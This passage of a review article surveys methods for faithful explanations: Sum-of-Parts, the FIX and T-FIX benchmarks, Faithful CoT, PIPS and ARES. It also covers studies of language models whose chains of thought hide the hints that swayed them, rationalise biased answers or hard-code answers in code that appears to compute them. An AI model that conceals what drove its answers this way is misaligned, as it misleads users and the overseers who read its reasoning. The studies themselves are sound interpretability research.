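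SOP did better in removal tests that Wong and his co-authors ran on ImageNet, but on MultiRC it had the worst deletion score of the 12 methods. They argue that the deletion test favours models that rely on a few features. If a model averages over several flowers in a picture, deleting one flower changes the prediction little, even when the explanation describes the model correctly. The objection is fair, but it also means that a large weight in SOP does not show that the model needs that group of features.

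### Voids and clusters in maps of matter

One use of SOP is in cosmology. Light from distant galaxies bends as it passes concentrations of matter, which slightly distorts the galaxies' apparent shapes. Cosmologists use the shapes of about 100 million galaxies to draw weak lensing maps, which show how matter is distributed. They want to use these maps to infer $\Omega_m$, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, and $\sigma_8$, which describes how unevenly the matter is spread. Neural networks can estimate both, but it is unclear which structures in the maps the networks rely on.

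You and colleagues, including the astrophysicists Helen Qu, Marco Gatti and Bhuvnesh Jain, turned such a network into an SOP model and trained it on simulated maps. You then sorted its groups into voids (large regions with less matter than average) and clusters (small, very dense spots). The voids that the model used had an average weight of 50.7% for $\Omega_m$ and 41.5% for $\sigma_8$, compared with 34.0% and 28.5% for the clusters it used. Many voids had a weight of 100%, which means the prediction depended only on that void.

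The finding that voids are important agrees with a 2020 study by Matilla and others, which applied ordinary attribution methods to maps with little noise. The Sum-of-Parts paper presents the greater weight of both structures for $\Omega_m$ as a new finding.

These numbers describe the SOP model, whose squared error is almost three times that of the original network, and the original network may work differently. The labels are also imprecise. In the paper's measure of how well groups match cosmological structures, a group counts as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels are very bright, so most of a "cluster" can be ordinary sky. The researchers ask whether voids do well simply because they cover much more of the sky, and they have yet to add realistic noise to the maps. The results are best read as hypotheses for cosmologists to test.

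### Measuring agreement with experts

SOP's groups were useful to the cosmologists because they resembled structures that cosmologists already reason about. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) was designed to measure this kind of resemblance across six datasets: matter maps, supernova observations, politeness, emotion, chest X-rays and gallbladder surgery. For each dataset, the researchers worked with experts on a rule that scores a group of features from 0 to 1. In surgery, the score is the group's overlap with an organ or safe region that surgeons outlined. For matter maps, the score is higher if the group is purely void or purely cluster.

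The FIXScore gives each feature the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does, and then averages over all features. Suppose an input has four features, and group {1,2} scores 1 while group {2,3} scores 0.5. The features get 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the FIXScore is about 0.56. Adding a group that covered feature 4 would raise the score. Repeating a group can also raise a score that is below 1. Listing {1,2} twice here would raise the FIXScore to about 0.58.

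Jin and colleagues tested standard ways of grouping features, such as cutting an image into regions of similar colour, and concluded that existing methods match expert knowledge poorly. The best scores were 0.34 on chest X-rays, 0.26 on supernovae and 0.12 on emotion.

Some results reflect how the score works more than how good the methods are. In surgery, a single group containing the whole image scored highest, at 0.46, compared with 0.36 for Segment Anything, a large image segmentation model. This group explains nothing because it selects everything, but it overlaps well with any large region that surgeons have outlined. On matter maps, random groups scored 0.551 and the best method 0.559, so the benchmark barely distinguishes good groups from arbitrary ones there.

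T-FIX applies the idea to explanations that language models write. Havaldar and colleagues chose seven tasks with 100 examples each, replacing the X-rays with predictions of cardiac arrest and sepsis. An AI research tool drafted a list of criteria for each task from the literature. Ten experts then corrected the lists, leaving about 90% of the entries unchanged. One sepsis criterion is that being over 65 raises the risk of rapid deterioration.

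A language model then splits each explanation into separate claims and discards those that the input does not support or that do not help explain the prediction. It compares the remaining claims with the criteria and rates each match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). The score is the average of each claim's best rating, with discarded claims counted as 0. An explanation with one complete match, one partial match, one irrelevant claim and one unsupported claim would score 0.375.

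The researchers tested six models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with four styles of prompt. Scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 in cosmology and psychology, but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis and from 0.22 to 0.68 for cardiac arrest. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. More accurate models did not consistently explain their predictions more like experts, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a doctor would recognise its reasoning.

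Experts reviewed 10 to 20 scored examples per task and largely agreed with the ratings, although the medical tasks first needed extra rounds of adjustment. But because the score averages over an explanation's claims, it does not penalise omissions. A sepsis explanation that mentions only the patient's advanced age could get full marks while ignoring blood pressure, heart rate and every laboratory result.

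## Reasoning chains that are executed or checked

A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, can also be unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in which the model's final answer is 0 but 0 appears nowhere in its reasoning. In another example, the model correctly reasons that a hummingbird weighs much more than a pea and then gives an answer that does not follow.

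When a model writes its reasoning and answer as one continuous text, nothing forces the answer to depend on the reasoning. If a user corrects a bad step and lets the model continue, the answer may still be wrong. Even if the reasoning and the answer agree, the reasoning may not have produced the answer.

### Translating a question into a program

In Faithful CoT, a language model writes a program with comments in plain English, and a solver runs the program to produce the answer. This makes the answer depend on the reasoning, and the solver always returns the same result for the same program.

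One of the paper's questions is whether a pear would sink in water. The model splits this into two subquestions, the density of a pear and the density of water, and answers both from memory. It writes the answers as statements in Datalog, a logic programming language, for example `Has_density("water", 1)`, and adds the condition under which the answer is yes. The Datalog interpreter runs the program and returns the answer that the pear would not sink.

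If the model had wrongly given the pear's density as 1.6, the interpreter would have output that pears sink. The explanation would be false but still faithful, and a reader could find the wrong density.

Other tasks need other solvers. For maths problems, the model writes Python programs. For questions about family relationships, a small engine applies rules such as "the son of one's daughter is one's grandson". For a kitchen robot, the model writes only the goal, in the planning language PDDL, and a planner works out the actions.

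### The results in 2023

Lyu and colleagues ran their main tests on Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI withdrew in March 2023. The table gives accuracy in percent with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. CLUTRR tests reasoning about family relationships, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

| Method | GSM8K | CLUTRR | StrategyQA |
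|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.6 | 42.0 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 63.3 | 48.5 | 72.5 |
| Faithful CoT | 72.3 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| Faithful CoT without the solver | 21.5 | 40.9 | – |

Without the solver, Codex wrote the program but had to work out the result itself. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, to barely above its accuracy with no reasoning. Codex could often set up a calculation correctly but could not carry it out.

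On StrategyQA, Faithful CoT did slightly worse than answering without any reasoning. Among the questions that only ordinary chain-of-thought prompting got right, the researchers found that 29% of Faithful CoT's errors were syntax errors, probably because Codex had seen little Datalog in training. Many of these questions are also hard because of the facts they require, and a solver cannot supply missing facts.

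The size of Faithful CoT's gain depended on the comparison. With a majority vote over 40 chains, its lead shrank from nine points to two on GSM8K but grew to 26 on CLUTRR. With GPT-4, it scored 95.0 on GSM8K against 64.9 for an ordinary chain in the researchers' own run, but OpenAI had published a score of 92.0 for GPT-4.

The researchers also asked crowd workers to check programs that had produced correct answers. The workers judged 92% of the maths chains fully correct, but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA, where a bad argument has an even chance of reaching the right answer. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its chain included the claim that Pakistan "includes Pakistan, Afghanistan, and India".

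GSM8K no longer separates the best models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists it among the benchmarks on which top scores rose to saturation (above 90%) between 2020 and 2025. Solvers can still help with formal logic. In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to test Logic-LM, a similar translate-and-solve method from 2023. Logic-LM scored 95.0 on the logic benchmark ProofWriter, compared with 87.1 for an ordinary chain of thought, and 88.7 against 76.6 on a set of ordering puzzles. But they limited every method to 1,000 tokens of output, which may have held back the ordinary chains.

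Translating problems into the solver's language remains the weak point. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) found that large models picked the right kind of solver for a problem at least 98% of the time. In small models, 60% to 80% of the errors came from invalid translations.

### What execution guarantees

Suppose someone asks how many cars are in a car park after two join the three already there, and the model writes the one-line program `answer = 5`. The solver runs it and returns 5. The program produced the answer, so the explanation is faithful in the paper's sense, but it doesn't explain why the answer is 5, because the language model worked that out before writing the line. Lyu and colleagues concede that their guarantee covers only the solving stage and that the translation stage "is still opaque".

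The guarantee also does not cover the comments, because the solver ignores them. Deleting all comments from the prompt barely changed accuracy on GSM8K (from 72.3 to 72.8). The comments are meant for users who cannot read code, so these users rely on the part of the explanation that has no guarantee. In the maths programs, the comments state which subquestions depend on which. The researchers estimate that 1.0% to 8.9% of the outputs broke at least one of their consistency rules, for example by using a value in the code that the comment had not listed.

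### When a program is the wrong tool

In *Once Upon an Input* (2025), Wong, Mayur Naik and two of Wong's students, Stein and Velingker, studied Program of Thought, an earlier method that asks a model to write a Python program for each question. On tasks suited to code, more than half of the programs from Gemini 2.0 Flash hard-coded the answer instead of computing it.

In one example, the question is how many large objects in a picture are in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. The program sets two counters to zero, works through the picture in comments, and then sets the counters to 2 and 1. It outputs 3, but the correct answer is 1. Another program tries to find an object's colour by processing the image file pixel by pixel, although the language model could have looked at the picture. It crashes because the file does not exist.

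Stein and colleagues propose Per-Instance Program Synthesis (PIPS), which works as follows:

1. **Choose a method.** Before solving the problem, the model rates it on ten criteria, such as how easily it can be formalised. A simple classifier uses the ratings to choose between a program and an ordinary chain of thought. Summarising a text, for instance, is a poor fit for code.
2. **Extract the input.** The model writes the relevant facts as structured data, such as a list of the objects in a picture with their colours and positions.
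3. **Write and check a program.** The program must compute the answer from this data. An evaluator, made up of a language model and a code interpreter, looks for hard-coded answers, syntax errors, results of the wrong type and unfinished code. The model then revises the program, up to a fixed number of times.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, PIPS cut the number of trivial programs by up to 75.6%. Its harmonic mean accuracy across 30 tasks, which gives extra weight to the weakest tasks, was 8.6 points higher than Program of Thought's with Gemini but only 0.8 points higher with GPT-4.1-mini. Replacing hard-coded answers raised accuracy on the affected questions by 5.2 points, compared with 20.0 points for repairing syntax errors. Hard-coded answers are often right, so the main benefit of replacing them is a better explanation.

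PIPS does not choose reliably between the two approaches. When only one of them gave the right answer, PIPS picked it 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. When it picks a chain of thought, the user gets ordinary prose with no guarantee.

Stein and colleagues also acknowledge that the extraction step "still lacks faithfulness guarantees". A model could compute the answer first and then list only the objects that fit it. The program would count those objects correctly and pass every check. Sum-of-Parts has the same gap, because its group generator processes the whole image before it picks the patches.

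### How often ordinary chains are unfaithful

Much reasoning cannot be turned into code, so it matters how far people can trust ordinary chains of thought. To measure this, Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints pointed to a wrong answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

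Twelve models with publicly available weights acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning 87.5% of the time, but in their final response only 28.6% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. The overall rate was 82.6% under a second grading method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test but 39% in an earlier one by Chen and others (2025), whose hints were less explicit. A chain that omits the hint may also be incomplete rather than misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that when a small Gemma model wrote 16 chains per question, the share of cases with a faithful chain rose to nearly 90% for one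 type of hint. Other models stayed below 50%, and the extra chains made little difference for two other types of hint.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found the problem without planting anything. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example, its stated reason was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

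The rate of these contradictory pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers counted a pair only when the model's errors leaned consistently toward yes or no, so the measure does not capture other kinds of unfaithfulness. They also note that a question's wording may change which facts a model recalls, which could produce the same pattern even if the model had not decided in advance.

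### Checking each step with ARES

ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability) checks chains written in ordinary language. Weiqiu You and colleagues designed it to detect errors that spread from one step to the next. Suppose a problem gives the equation $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$. A model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, multiplies out incorrectly to get $5x = 9x - 20$, and concludes that $x = 5$. The last step is correct algebra, but it depends on the two earlier mistakes. A checker that reads the whole chain at once may approve it.

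ARES separates the claims given in the problem from the claims that the model derives. It relies on an entailment model, which estimates the probability that a set of premises supports a further claim. In the experiments, this is usually a language model that picks one of seven labels, from "very likely" (1.0) to "very unlikely" (0.0). One run goes as follows:

1. Keep each given claim with probability 0.95.
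2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the kept claims support the next derived claim.
3. Add that claim to the kept ones with the probability just obtained, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the end of the chain.

A claim's score is its average entailment probability over many runs. For example, suppose claim A has a probability of 0.6, and claim B has a probability of 0.9 if A is among the premises and 0.1 otherwise. The score for B is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. A checker that always included A among the premises would score B at 0.9.

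The researchers illustrate ARES with a puzzle from ClaimTrees, a dataset they generated from meaningless symbols. A rule such as VD → H3 means anyone who has VD can derive H3. The reasoning chain has already reached VD before these four claims. The table compares ARES with a check that accepts all earlier claims as premises, and with LLM-Judge, a language model that grades the whole chain at once.

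| Claim | Correct verdict | ARES | All earlier claims accepted | LLM-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use VD → H3 to derive H3 | sound | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use H3 → AZ to derive AZ | sound | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Use AZ → SG to derive SG | unsound | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use SG → C6 to derive C6 | unsound | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule AZ → SG does not exist, and all three methods catch the error. The rule SG → C6 does exist, so a checker that still includes SG in the chain can accept the last claim. ARES gave the false claim a probability of zero, so it never kept that claim, and without SG nothing supports C6. The two sound claims score below 1 probably in part because ARES sometimes drops a given rule that they need.

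### Where ARES works and where it does not

The researchers classify steps as sound or unsound using the score cut-off that works best on labelled examples. They report Macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and gives sound and unsound steps equal weight. The table compares ARES with the best of seven other methods on each dataset, first with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model and then with the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

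| Dataset | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Best other | ARES, Qwen3-4B | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (maths) | 64.0 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench (long chains) | 70.8 | 69.9 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
| ClaimTrees (synthetic) | 90.3 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 58.9 | 51.7 | 60.1 |

With GPT-4o-mini, ARES averages 72.1%. Its lead comes mostly from ClaimTrees, where it stays at 89% or higher on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fall to between 30% and 40%. But the researchers built ClaimTrees to contain the kind of error that ARES targets. On PRMBench, LLM-Judge is level with ARES, and on DeltaBench the check that accepts all earlier claims is only 0.9 points behind. The researchers attribute this to errors seldom spreading in these two datasets, or to annotators not always marking the spread when it happened.

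With Qwen3-4B, ARES loses on three of the four datasets. Weiqiu You and colleagues found that this model often accepts the next claim whether or not it follows. ARES then keeps false claims as premises, which removes its main advantage.

### What the ARES certificate covers

ARES borrows its guarantee from soft stability, with claims in place of image patches. For a chain with $m$ derived claims,

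$$N \geq \frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are enough for every score to be within $\varepsilon$ of its true average at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The only new term is $m$, because the proof divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the claims.

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, a chain of 10 claims needs 265 runs and one of 50 claims needs 346. Each run queries the entailment model once per claim, so the totals are 2,650 and 17,300 queries. In practice ARES makes fewer queries because it reuses the result whenever the same premises and claim come up again. In the experiments, it needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical total.

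ARES's certificate covers only sampling error, so Qwen3-4B's scores on DeltaBench have the same certificate as GPT-4o-mini's, even though Qwen3-4B's scores barely help to find errors. ARES also assumes the given claims are factually correct. If a patient's record contains the wrong blood pressure, a diagnosis that follows from it can get a high score.

A sound chain may also have had no effect on the answer. ARES evaluates only the text, so it would give the same score to reasoning that led a model to its answer and to identical reasoning that the model generated afterwards. Gemini's argument about hemispheres is valid, and a good entailment model should score it highly. Only reversing the question reveals that Gemini may have been biased towards "no" from the start. Faithful CoT has the opposite weakness, since its chain about Karachi did produce the answer even though part of the chain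 was false.
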